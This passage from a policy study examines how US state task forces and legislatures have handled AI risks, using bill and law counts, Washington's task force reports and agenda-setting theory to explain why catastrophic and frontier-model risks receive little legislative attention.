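Washington's task force had to report three times, which makes the state a good place to look for change over time. The Washington State Attorney General's Office dates the reports to December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026. The study covers only the December 2024 report.

At the task force's first meeting in July 2024, a speaker from a Seattle AI safety group used the public comment period to ask members to consider scenarios with catastrophic loss of life, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. He also thought two years was too long to wait for recommendations.

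Five months later, the Washington State Attorney General's Office published the *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). Its section on policy considerations nearly summarizes the upper half of the table. It covers training data, copyright, privacy, opaque decisions about jobs and loans, and facial recognition that makes far more errors on darker-skinned women. It also covers fake images of political candidates, sexual images of children, and the electricity that data centers use. The section does not mention weapons or loss of control.

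The legislators who wrote the task force's charter noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of certain highly capable models to share safety test results. The task force's own summary of the order omits that requirement and covers only privacy, civil liberties and the government's internal use of AI. Members made one recommendation that year, to close a gap in the law on fabricated images of child sexual abuse.

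By the next year, task force members knew much more about catastrophic risk. The *Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) includes a survey of what other governments were doing. It describes California's new law and its protocols for "catastrophic risks", as well as a bill in Congress that would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems for the likelihood of severe incidents, such as loss of control or use as a weapon by adversaries. In both cases, the report presents the risks as other people's concerns and doesn't discuss them further.

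The closest they came to raising a concern of their own was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. They wrote that open release creates challenges for national security because the developer "loses all control over its subsequent use" and cannot stop others from adapting the model to create dangerous content or disinformation. "Control" here means a company's control over copies of its product, and they were not suggesting that the model would act by itself. Their next example was that someone might modify an open model in ways that amplify its biases.

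None of the eight recommendations in the 2025 report follows up on this. The most ambitious would require developers and users of high-risk AI to adopt a recognized framework for managing risk and to disclose how they do it. Members defined high-risk systems broadly, as those that could significantly affect people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights. But they then listed what regulators should consider:

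- the effect on individuals' rights;
- the severity of harm from an incorrect or biased decision;
- the vulnerability of the people affected;
- the sector, such as health care or recruitment.

A regulator applying this list would never have to ask how many people a system could harm at once, which is the deciding question under the catastrophic risk laws. One of the frameworks that members suggested, a voluntary European code for general-purpose models, covers large-scale risks from advanced AI, but a company could choose a different framework.

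The 2025 report also shows a weakness in counting mentions. Under the rule that Migineishvili and colleagues used, a strict reader would give Washington a zero for loss of control because members never called it a risk themselves, but a lenient reader might count the sentence about the federal bill. As more states and members of Congress propose laws on catastrophic risk, more task forces will describe those proposals in passing. A repeat of the study could then record a sharp rise in mentions even if no state had changed what it wanted to do. Scoring these subdomains from 0 to 2 for depth, as the researchers did for sectors, would avoid this problem.

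For their last six months, members planned to examine data centers' energy demand and chatbots that simulate a friend or romantic partner, neither of which the charter had named. On these companion chatbots, they cited research on harm to minors' mental health, two lawsuits in which parents blamed a chatbot for a child's suicide, and a letter to AI companies from a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general.

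The charter did name cybersecurity, which went to the subcommittee on government efficiency. That subcommittee had so far worked on guidelines for agencies that buy AI and on training and support for public employees. The public safety subcommittee had looked into facial recognition, license plate readers and police reports written with AI. So the charter's narrow wording can't fully explain why Washington's task force passed over catastrophic risk.

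The Washington State AI Task Force's final report appeared on July 1, 2026. That April, members had voted for two more recommendations, rules for companion chatbots and a permanent advisory body on AI (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026), bringing the total over two years to eleven. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), a lobbyist's briefing for insurance agents, lists all eleven and describes the main themes as algorithmic discrimination, transparency and the disclosure of training data. No recommendation concerns frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

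The task force has disbanded, and GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) reports that a new technology policy team in the attorney general's office will continue its work. Legislators have so far enacted four of the task force's eleven recommendations in whole or in part. The resulting laws cover companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI to deny care, license plate readers, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

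## Which risks do state bills and laws address?

States have passed hundreds of AI laws, but only a handful concern catastrophic risk. The largest groups are laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and laws on how the state government studies or uses AI. Frontier safety laws, which require developers of frontier models to plan for, disclose or report catastrophic risks, were a little over 1% of the AI laws states enacted in 2025, and the share for 2026 is probably similar. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as an AI law, and is 50% under the narrowest definition in use.

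### How many bills and laws are there?

Legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's public tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. They introduced 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, about 12% of that year's bills. In 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 bills by March 20, according to NCSL figures cited in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

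These totals are broad. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes task forces, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles in its definition of "AI-related." *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, reports that NCSL counted 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted only 210 bills in 2025 that could affect companies that develop or use AI. It left out changes to criminal law, bills on elections and housing, and bills that mention AI only in passing.

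People choose which number to cite partly for political reasons. In March 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills that year when he argued for a single federal standard. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, Hayden (2026) responded that states had enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and that only 33 of them (12%) placed specific rules on AI developers or on businesses and others that use AI. Most bills fail, so a count of bills is much higher than a count of laws. Neither count is much help in telling which risks legislators had in mind.

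### What the bills are about

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used a computer to sort 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 came from the states or Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. The researchers searched for keywords such as "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" and "frontier model", then removed budget bills and most bills that touched on AI only slightly.

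They sorted the bills with a topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It ignores word order and meaning. The algorithm looks for a small number of word lists, called "topics", that best account for the text of all the bills. If "patient", "hospital" and "nursing" often appear in the same bills, they end up near the top of the same list. The algorithm then estimates how much of each bill belongs to each topic, so a bill might be 70% one topic and 30% another. People have to read the lists and name the topics.

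The process produced 12 topics. Pham and colleagues counted a bill under a topic if the model gave that topic a probability of at least 25%, and only 45 bills fell below that level for every topic. They then merged the 12 topics by hand into seven clusters. The table gives the number of state bills in each cluster and its share of the 1,564.

| Cluster | State bills | Share of state bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
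| Synthetic content and generative AI (mostly deepfakes and labels for AI content) | 497 | 32% |
| AI task forces | 409 | 26% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 18% |
| AI and education | 277 | 18% |
| AI and health | 170 | 11% |
| AI and law enforcement | 133 | 9% |
| Social media safety | 96 | 6% |

The shares add up to about 120% because a bill can belong to more than one cluster. Every state introduced at least one bill on synthetic content. Task forces to study AI were the second most common cluster.

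Some measures in the health and education clusters don't look much like AI policy, so the counts for those two clusters are probably too high. The bills that the model placed most confidently in the health cluster include one from Virginia that would require emergency departments to have a physician on duty. The education cluster includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural forum. The deepfake and task force clusters are more trustworthy because their vocabulary is distinctive. For example, the leading words of the task force topic are "member", "task", "force" and "appoint".

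### Why no cluster covers catastrophic risk

None of the seven clusters is about weapons, loss of control or frontier models. The collection should still include most bills on frontier models, because Pham and colleagues searched for "frontier model".

A theme needs a lot of text to get its own word list. With only 12 lists to cover about 1,800 bills, the overall fit is best when each list captures vocabulary that recurs in a hundred bills or more. The smallest cluster, social media safety, has 106 bills, including those from Congress. A dozen frontier bills would be under 1% of the collection, and giving them their own list would improve the fit very little. Pham and colleagues also used a version of the method designed to find robust topics, which makes a rare theme less likely to get a list.

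Frontier bills also share much of their vocabulary with bills on discrimination. Both impose duties on "developers" and require them to assess "risk". One of the 12 topics has the leading words "risk", "high", "deployer", "developer", "decision" and "consumer", which fit the 2024 Colorado law on consequential decisions well.

Vermont's H 341 would create "oversight and safety standards" for "inherently dangerous artificial intelligence systems". The model gave it a probability of at least 70% of belonging to the topic headed by "risk" and "high". That topic is in the consumer protection cluster, so the bill is grouped with a Georgia bill against discrimination by AI systems. A reader who saw only the cluster totals would not know about H 341.

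The placement is less wrong than it first looks, because H 341 does mix the two concerns. A legislative tracker from IAPP, described below, marks it as having provisions on foundation or frontier models, automated decisions and generative AI. But some of the 288 state bills in the cluster must be mostly about catastrophic risk, and the model doesn't show how many.

The lack of a cluster about pathogens or rogue AI does set a rough upper limit on the number of such bills. If legislators had introduced a hundred of them, words such as "biological" and "catastrophic" would very likely have formed a topic. Finding out whether there were five or fifty requires a direct count.

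### What the laws are about

Hayden read and sorted the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, using lists from NCSL and MultiState. A law could again go into several categories.

| Category | States | Laws | Share of 276 laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government use, committees and task forces | 34 | 85 | 31% |
| Deepfakes | 38 | 82 | 30% |
| Consumer protections | 28 | 69 | 25% |
| Education | 30 | 46 | 17% |
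| Budgets | 28 | 43 | 16% |
| Health care | 17 | 25 | 9% |
| Economic development | 14 | 20 | 7% |
| Contracts and personal rights (such as control over one's voice) | 8 | 17 | 6% |

Deepfake laws mainly address political advertising (30 laws), sexual images of adults (29) and sexual images of children (26). Most of them punish the person who makes or shares the fake and impose no requirements on AI companies.

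Hayden has no category for frontier models. He discusses California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act under transparency, a subgroup of consumer protections with 19 laws in 10 states. The subgroup also includes laws requiring businesses to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Hayden calls requirements to publish safety protocols a popular kind of transparency law, but only California and New York had enacted one by the end of 2025, which makes two laws out of 276, or 0.7%.

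The two laws in his national security category don't address catastrophic risk either. They come from Oregon and Kansas and stop state employees from using certain foreign AI services, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They protect the state government's data and devices from a foreign supplier, but don't deal with what a powerful model could help a user do.

The closest thing to an exception is a Montana law that Hayden lists under economic development. It mainly protects a "right to compute", which limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing resources. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI, although Gluck and colleagues note that a plan prepared under federal rules meets this requirement. An AI failure at a power plant could hurt many people, so at least one law that bears on large-scale harm is left out if we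 count only frontier safety laws.

The risks that states legislate on also differ from the ones their task forces raise. Task forces named unfair discrimination most often, and Hayden found 26 laws on automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination, most of them narrow. None of the broad discrimination bills modeled on Colorado's became law in 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, when Colorado cut back its own law. Eight task forces warned about inequality or worse jobs, and states responded mostly by paying for training. The clearest job protection on Hayden's list is a New York law against replacing government employees with AI. Catastrophic risk therefore gets the fewest laws, but states may also do little about risks that their officials often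 discuss.

By contrast, few if any of the task force reports discussed chatbots at length, yet legislators moved fast to regulate them. Hayden counted 10 chatbot laws in eight states through 2025. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted another 14 on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, eight in states where Republicans control both the legislature and the governorship and six in states where Democrats do. Engine, a group that represents startups, calls chatbots by far the largest category of AI legislation in 2026, with close to 100 bills in 34 states (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026).

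### What share of AI laws concern catastrophic risk?

Two state laws from 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, address catastrophic risks. Their share of that year's AI laws varies widely depending on what counts as an AI law, so the table shows the share under each definition.

| Who counted | What they counted | Laws | Share that are frontier safety laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brennen | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately | 159 | 1.3% |
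| MultiState | All AI-related laws, including task forces and budget items | 144 | 1.4% |
| MultiState | Only laws with mandates on private companies that build or use AI | 28 | 7% |
| Gluck and colleagues | Laws with direct obligations for industry | 20 | 10% |
| IAPP | Private-sector laws that are not limited to one industry | 4 | 50% |

Gluck and colleagues counted 20 laws in October 2025, but nine of these, including the two frontier bills, were still awaiting a governor's decision. If governors vetoed some of the other seven, the frontier bills' share would be a little above 10%.

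The last row comes from IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which leaves out laws that apply only to government, create task forces, or cover a single sector such as employment. As of March 3, 2026, it listed eight signed laws, four of them from 2025. Two of those four, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, concern frontier models. The other two are from Texas and Utah.

The top two rows best show what state legislatures spend their effort on, because they count deepfake laws as well as laws like SB 53. By that measure, a little over 1% is the fairest single figure for 2025. Other broad counts give similar results. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states, which makes the share about 2%. The rows further down better show what a large AI company has to comply with, and frontier safety is a major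 theme there.

There are so few frontier safety laws that a single new one can change their share substantially. When MultiState published its November 2025 analysis, it had counted 136 laws and the RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature, so the share was 1 in 136, or 0.7%. It doubled a month later, after the governor signed the act. By comparison, 67 of MultiState's 144 laws for 2025 dealt with deepfakes, more than 30 for each frontier safety law.

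Counting laws also gives each one equal weight. One of the 2025 laws on MultiState's list requires food delivery platforms in California to let customers reach a human. It counts as much as SB 53, which governs how the largest AI developers manage the risk of mass death. Weighting laws by how much they require, or by how much harm they might prevent, would give frontier safety a larger share, but there are no agreed weights.

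The data for 2026 are less complete. Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. None of the 109 was a new frontier safety law like California's, because Illinois's bill had passed the legislature but was not yet law. It has since become law, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, lists three states with such laws.

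The Center on Technology Policy publishes its full-year figures each December. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a technology trade association's year-end review on December 1. It reports that nearly every state in session introduced AI bills, but it gives no total. The 2025 count rose from 121 on July 1 to 159 at the end of the year, an increase of 31%. If 2026 follows the same pattern, the total will be about 143 laws, and Illinois's law will be 0.7% of them.

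A broader count would also include New York's amendment to the RAISE Act and Connecticut's protections for employees of frontier developers, for a total of 3 in 143, or about 2%. The 2026 share is therefore between 0.7% and 2%, about the same as the year before, even though chatbot laws multiplied.

### What share of bills concern it?

So few bills become law that a few governors' decisions can distort the picture, so it helps to look at the bills legislators introduced. Gluck and colleagues put 2.9% of the 2025 bills in their chart, or six or seven bills, under "frontier/foundation" and another 5.4% under "AI safety". Government use (14.6%) and high-risk or automated decisions (11.7%) were much larger categories. Besides California and New York, states with frontier proposals included Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois.

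Those percentages come from a narrow collection of 210 bills. MultiState counted 1,208 bills for the same year, and six or seven frontier bills would be about 0.5% of that total. Combining two trackers is crude, partly because MultiState counts matching bills in the two chambers separately, but the correct figure is unlikely to be far above 1%.

IAPP's tracker allows a similar calculation for early 2026. It lists 57 bills, counting matching House and Senate versions once, and marks each by the kind of AI it covers. Thirteen of them, from 10 states, have provisions specific to frontier models, foundation models or "general-purpose" systems:

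- 13 of 57 bills is 23%.
- Six of the 13 apply only to such models, and 6 of 57 is 11%.
- Against the 800 or more bills that NCSL had counted by March 20, 13 bills is at most 1.6%, and six is at most 0.8%.

IAPP's mark covers more than "frontier safety". It would include a bill requiring developers of ordinary general-purpose models to disclose something about bias, and one of the 13 bills, from New York, also has provisions on automated decisions and on AI systems generally. The list also includes bills carried over from 2025, such as Michigan's. The true share of catastrophic risk bills in early 2026 was therefore probably closer to 1% than 2%.

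The 10 states were Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New York, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. Illinois had four of the 13 bills. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all Republican-led, had one each, so interest extended beyond the states with laws.

The scarcity of frontier safety laws in 2025 seems to have come mainly from how few bills were proposed, rather than from legislatures rejecting them. Two of the six or seven frontier bills became law that year, around 30%, compared with 12% of all the AI bills MultiState tracked. Two successes are far too few to show that frontier bills are more likely to pass. More frontier bills were proposed in 2026, but they did worse. Only Illinois's became a full frontier safety law, while Connecticut kept only the protections for employees.

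### Why a collection with many federal documents looks different

The best-known attempt to map AI rules by risk gives a rather different impression. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the AI Risk Repository, worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to rate about 1,000 documents in CSET's AGORA collection against the Repository's 24 subdomains. The five that most documents covered were:

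- security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and attacks on them;
- governance failure;
- lack of capability or robustness;
- compromise of privacy;
- lack of transparency.

The list omits discrimination, which ranked first among the task forces. Robustness, or whether a system works reliably, ranks third, although only four of 18 task force reports raised it. A reader might conclude that American lawmakers care a great deal about safety and security and that the task forces are unusual.

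The difference arises mainly because most documents in the collection are federal. Congress and federal agencies are responsible for the armed forces, intelligence and much of the country's technical standard-setting, and they write rules for testing and securing the AI they buy or fund. In a pilot study of more than 950 documents, CSET found that national security was one of the three most covered sectors, along with public administration and scientific research. States have little reason to write about military AI, but they make most criminal law, so they have good reason to write about fake nude photographs.

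The type of document probably matters too. AGORA includes regulations and standards as well as laws, and a long federal framework can touch on a dozen risks, while a state law against election deepfakes deals with one. A map that records every risk a document covers therefore gives more weight to long frameworks. Pham and colleagues found a similar divide between Congress and the states in their own collection, where Congress accounted for 23% of the task force bills but only 8% of those on synthetic content.

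The top-ranked subdomain, security, covers weaknesses that let an attacker break into or manipulate an AI system, rather than catastrophic risk. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are a separate subdomain. That subdomain and the one on AI pursuing its own goals both rank among the 14 between the five most covered and the five least covered, so the published rankings don't support the view that federal documents are full of warnings about catastrophe.

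Readers should treat the rankings with some caution because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the rating. The team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the document only contains language about governance. That tendency would be strongest for "governance failure", since nearly every document in a collection of laws and policies discusses oversight. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covers more than 1,000 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a full validation study is still under way.

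The least covered subdomains in the rankings include concentration of power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, all of which Migineishvili and colleagues also identified as gaps in the task force reports.

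## Why do legislators attend to other AI risks first?

Legislators hear about far more problems than they can deal with, and they don't simply pick the most serious. Political scientists call the problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time the agenda, and they call the process of getting onto it agenda-setting. Research on agenda-setting explains much of the pattern in state AI policy. It suggests that a harm would reach the agenda slowly if it has not happened yet, has no victims in the state and no committee is responsible for it, even if many legislators thought it was real. Some legislators probably also think a catastrophe is unlikely, and it is hard to tell how much of the neglect comes from that.

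### Problems, policies and politics

The most widely used theory comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask experts for solutions and then choose the best one. He described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently:

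- problems, where officials' attention jumps from one issue to another;
- policies, where researchers, legislative staff and interest groups develop proposals over years and revise them until other specialists find them acceptable;
- politics, where elections, lobbying and the public mood change what officials are willing to do.

Major change becomes possible when the three come together, usually for a short time that Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Attention moves faster than anyone can draft a good proposal, so policy entrepreneurs, people or groups that invest time and resources in promoting a policy, prepare solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon wrote about the federal government, but Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review of 311 studies that applied his theory between 2000 and 2014, about a third of them to subnational politics.

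Officials learn about problems in three main ways, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Indicators are statistics that show a problem changing, feedback is what officials learn from evaluating existing programs, and focusing events are sudden, visible harms that draw official attention. State officials had all three for facial recognition. Published error rates were far higher for darker-skinned women, police departments already used the software, and Robert Williams, a Michigan man, was wrongfully arrested after it misidentified him. Officials had almost none of this for catastrophic AI risk, because there were no deaths to count and states had no frontier model programs to evaluate.

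The evidence officials notice also depends on their job. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. The great majority of the events and indicators they cited concerned economic benefits or international rivalry, and few concerned social or ethical harms. State officials, who oversee police and benefit programs, took up discrimination more readily.

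In the policy stream, a proposal survives if it is technically feasible, fits specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and has a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected officials. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep attending to a problem only if they know a solution exists. Before September 2025, a legislator worried about catastrophic AI risk had no state law to copy, and a task force member who raised it in 2024 would have had little to recommend. If this explanation is right, attention should have risen after California passed SB 53. The evidence is mixed. Legislators proposed more frontier bills in 2026, and Connecticut asked its new working group about general-purpose models, but only Illinois passed a full frontier safety law.

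A slow start is normal, though. *A Guide to AI Legislative Advocacy* (2024), a presentation by the law firm Orrick, counts about 30 broad consumer privacy bills introduced in 2017 and 70 in 2018, when California passed its privacy law. Legislators introduced roughly 580 over the next two years, one of which the pandemic disrupted, and none became law. In 2023 and 2024, seven passed each year.

The politics stream depends partly on how directly a problem affects the people in power. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a checklist that Zahariadis derived from Kingdon's theory. It covers who has the authority to act, how people understand the problem, how severe and urgent it seems, and how directly it affects decision-makers. Political deepfakes affect legislators very directly because every legislator is also a candidate, and political advertising is the most common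 subject of deepfake laws. Catastrophic risk is more severe than a fake campaign video, but it feels much more remote.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

Kingdon's theory explains change better than it explains why so many policies stay the same for decades. In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory. They argued that a small group of officials and interests often holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institutions decide it. Policy barely changes until outsiders get a hearing at another institution, and then it may change very fast. For example, a small circle of supporters ran American civilian nuclear power for years and presented it as a symbol of progress, until critics who saw it as dangerous found other institutions that would listen.

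*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) attributes much of this stop-and-start pattern to "institutional friction", the obstacles between what the public wants and what governments produce. State legislatures have a lot of this friction, in part because their sessions are short.

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. By Orrick's count, state legislators introduced 67 AI bills that year and 725 in 2024. But most of the new attention went to subjects that legislatures already handled, such as crime, education, health care and the state's own purchasing.

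The theory implies that a subject without a committee, such as catastrophic risk, will get little routine attention, because no chair has a particular reason to schedule a hearing on it. It also implies that neglect can end abruptly, so catastrophic risk's current share of AI laws, about 1%, is a poor guide to its share in five years.

The lack of an established policy area may even help advocates a little, because no group already controls the issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing which established policy area to attach a new issue to. Someone promoting a frontier safety bill could present it as consumer protection, emergency planning or national security, and each would bring in different committees, allies and opponents.

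### What makes an event a focusing event

Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and gave Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event a more precise definition. According to DeLeo and colleagues, one of whom is Birkland himself, a potential focusing event:

- is sudden;
- is relatively rare;
- causes harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
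- affects, or could affect, a particular place or community;
- becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland called such events "potential" because no one can tell beforehand which of them will change the agenda.

A forecast doesn't meet this definition. Researchers' warnings build up gradually, and when a laboratory test shows that a model could help make a weapon, specialists usually learn of it well before the public does. But the definition doesn't require mass death. A near miss that frightened one city would meet it, and some of the AI security incidents of 2026 might too.

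Even real disasters often lead to little policy change. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to create opportunities for such change, which arise more often as officials accumulate experience with a problem, including that of neighboring places. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because opposing sides fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Unlike the spill, COVID-19 unfolded gradually and in many places. It dominated the attention of Congress and the press, but by early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues saw little sign that governments had learned lessons from it that they could apply to similar hazards.

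Prevention also earns politicians little credit. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, Murphy interviews DeLeo, who studies why governments prepare so little for foreseeable harms. In most fields, governments spend far more on relief than on preparation, and they are reluctant to commit scarce money to problems that may never occur. When preparation succeeds, no one can easily show that it did anything. DeLeo thinks indicators are the most promising way to get officials to act early, as counts of cases and deaths do for bird flu. Catastrophic AI risk has possible indicators too, such as new models' scores on tests of weapons knowledge, but someone would need to explain to legislators why rising scores should worry them.

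### How companion chatbots reached the agenda

Companion chatbots became one of the most active subjects in state AI policy within about two years, and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides were a major reason. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of their 16-year-old son. Washington's task force cited two such lawsuits when it took up companion chatbots.

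The suits gave legislators a named victim, a named company and a written account of what the chatbot had allegedly told a child. Anyone could understand the accusation without knowing how a language model works. Advocates of catastrophic risk laws have no comparable case to show. American courts generally hear claims only from people who have suffered harm or are about to, so no one can sue over a pathogen that an AI system might someday help design. Without a lawsuit, there is no legal process to make a company's internal records public.

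Researchers and state attorneys general also warned about the risks chatbots pose to minors, which added to the pressure on legislators. Deaths in separate incidents don't count toward the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but they may hold legislators' attention longer than one large accident would, since each can bring another grieving family to a hearing.

Legislators were also ready to believe that chatbots harm teenagers. Kingdon thought major events might not hold attention unless they reinforced a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Parents and politicians had argued for years about what social media does to children, and a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager fits easily into that argument. An AI system that evades its developer mostly reminds people of films, which may make a legislator reluctant to bring it up.

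Complaints about companion chatbots concerned a product that hurt children, so they fit existing committees on consumer protection and child welfare, even though no legislature had a standing committee on chatbots. The remedies were also inexpensive and simple to write into a bill, such as requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. Frontier safety laws are harder to explain, and their benefit, if they work, is that a disaster does not happen.

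Finally, the issue had supporters in both parties. Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed similar numbers of companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Advocacy groups encouraged this bipartisan support. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide*, written for legislators' offices, lists effects on children and teenagers among AI's five most pressing challenges and suggests ways to talk about AI that connect with ordinary people.

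The lawsuits very likely made the laws come sooner, since they gave sponsors an answer to anyone who said the harm was speculative. But the order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the laws. Some legislators might have extended their social media bills to chatbots anyway, and the spread of ChatGPT among teenagers would have worried parents even without a court case.

Legislators neglect catastrophic risk for reasons beyond its being in the future. Most of the task forces wrote in 2024, when large job losses from AI were still mainly a prediction, yet nearly half of them named inequality or worse jobs, and most of the recent task force proposals mentioned work or skills. Labor committees, workforce agencies and unions already dealt with job loss, which had a long history from earlier automation. Legislators seem willing to act on a forecast if it resembles something they already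 deal with and an organized group cares about it. Catastrophic risk had neither advantage in most states.

### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, tested what gets state legislators interested in AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, basic background on the think tank. Each also emphasized either economic and technological competition or AI's ethical implications.

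Schiff and Schiff's journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised legislative offices' engagement by 28% over the control. Stories, including one about Robert Williams's arrest, raised it by 34%, so they were about as effective. An office counted as engaged if anyone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

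These percentages are relative to the control group, so a 34% increase could still mean that few offices responded. A click is also a very weak sign of interest and may have come from a staff member. The experiment shows what gets an office to look at an issue, an early step in agenda-setting, but not what gets a legislator to sponsor a bill.

The choice of theme made no detectable difference. Offices responded to competition with China, a broad trend with no individual victim, as readily as to ethical harms. This is evidence against the claim that legislators respond only to local victims. It suggests that a well-told story about a future danger might get their attention, but Schiff and Schiff did not test a story about catastrophe.

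Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more. This fits with the first frontier safety laws passing in California, New York and Illinois, which all have long sessions. Offices in states with less AI legislation also engaged more, which suggests that unfamiliarity with AI did not keep legislators from engaging.

### What legislators said in 2022, and what Idaho did in 2019

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators from late 2021 to early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. None of these offices were in California or Texas. About 65% of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

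In one question, respondents chose between the view that AI's benefits are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too hard to address, and the view that those risks are "a major concern" that innovators should take more seriously. Seventy-three percent chose the second view, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents also thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

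The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a real ten-point difference between the parties. Legislators who cared about AI were also more likely to answer. Even so, given the results, general indifference to AI risk is unlikely to explain the neglect of catastrophic risk. But most respondents probably took the broad phrase "social and ethical risks" to mean things like bias and privacy.

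Jacobson and colleagues found differences between the parties when they asked about particular uses of AI. The table shows the percentage of each party's respondents who thought a use's risks outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons in the military | 65% | 29% |
| Personalized recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
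| Automation of labor | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The parties agreed most closely on social media recommendations and self-driving vehicles. Both worried considerably about social media recommendations, which is consistent with the bipartisan support that chatbot laws later received. They disagreed most about weapons, but that question concerned weapons for military use, not criminals using chatbots to make weapons.

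Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed, and the Idaho case shows how a risk can be dismissed as hypothetical. In 2019, Idaho's House considered a bill on software that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters argued that the software could be racially biased. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's criminal defense lawyers, opposed the bill because he thought the existing bail system was visibly unfair, while bias in algorithms was only "a theoretical potential problem".

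Two things changed the debate. An ACLU representative told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit against Idaho over Medicaid decisions informed by algorithms, and some members who had opposed the bill became interested. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, also agreed to drop the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The legislature unanimously passed what remained, a requirement to open the software's workings to public inspection.

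A trade association for bail insurers also helped the bill. The insurers stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail, and the association's director was central to drafting and amending the bill. Frontier safety laws have no obvious equivalent backer, because no established industry is losing money today to the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

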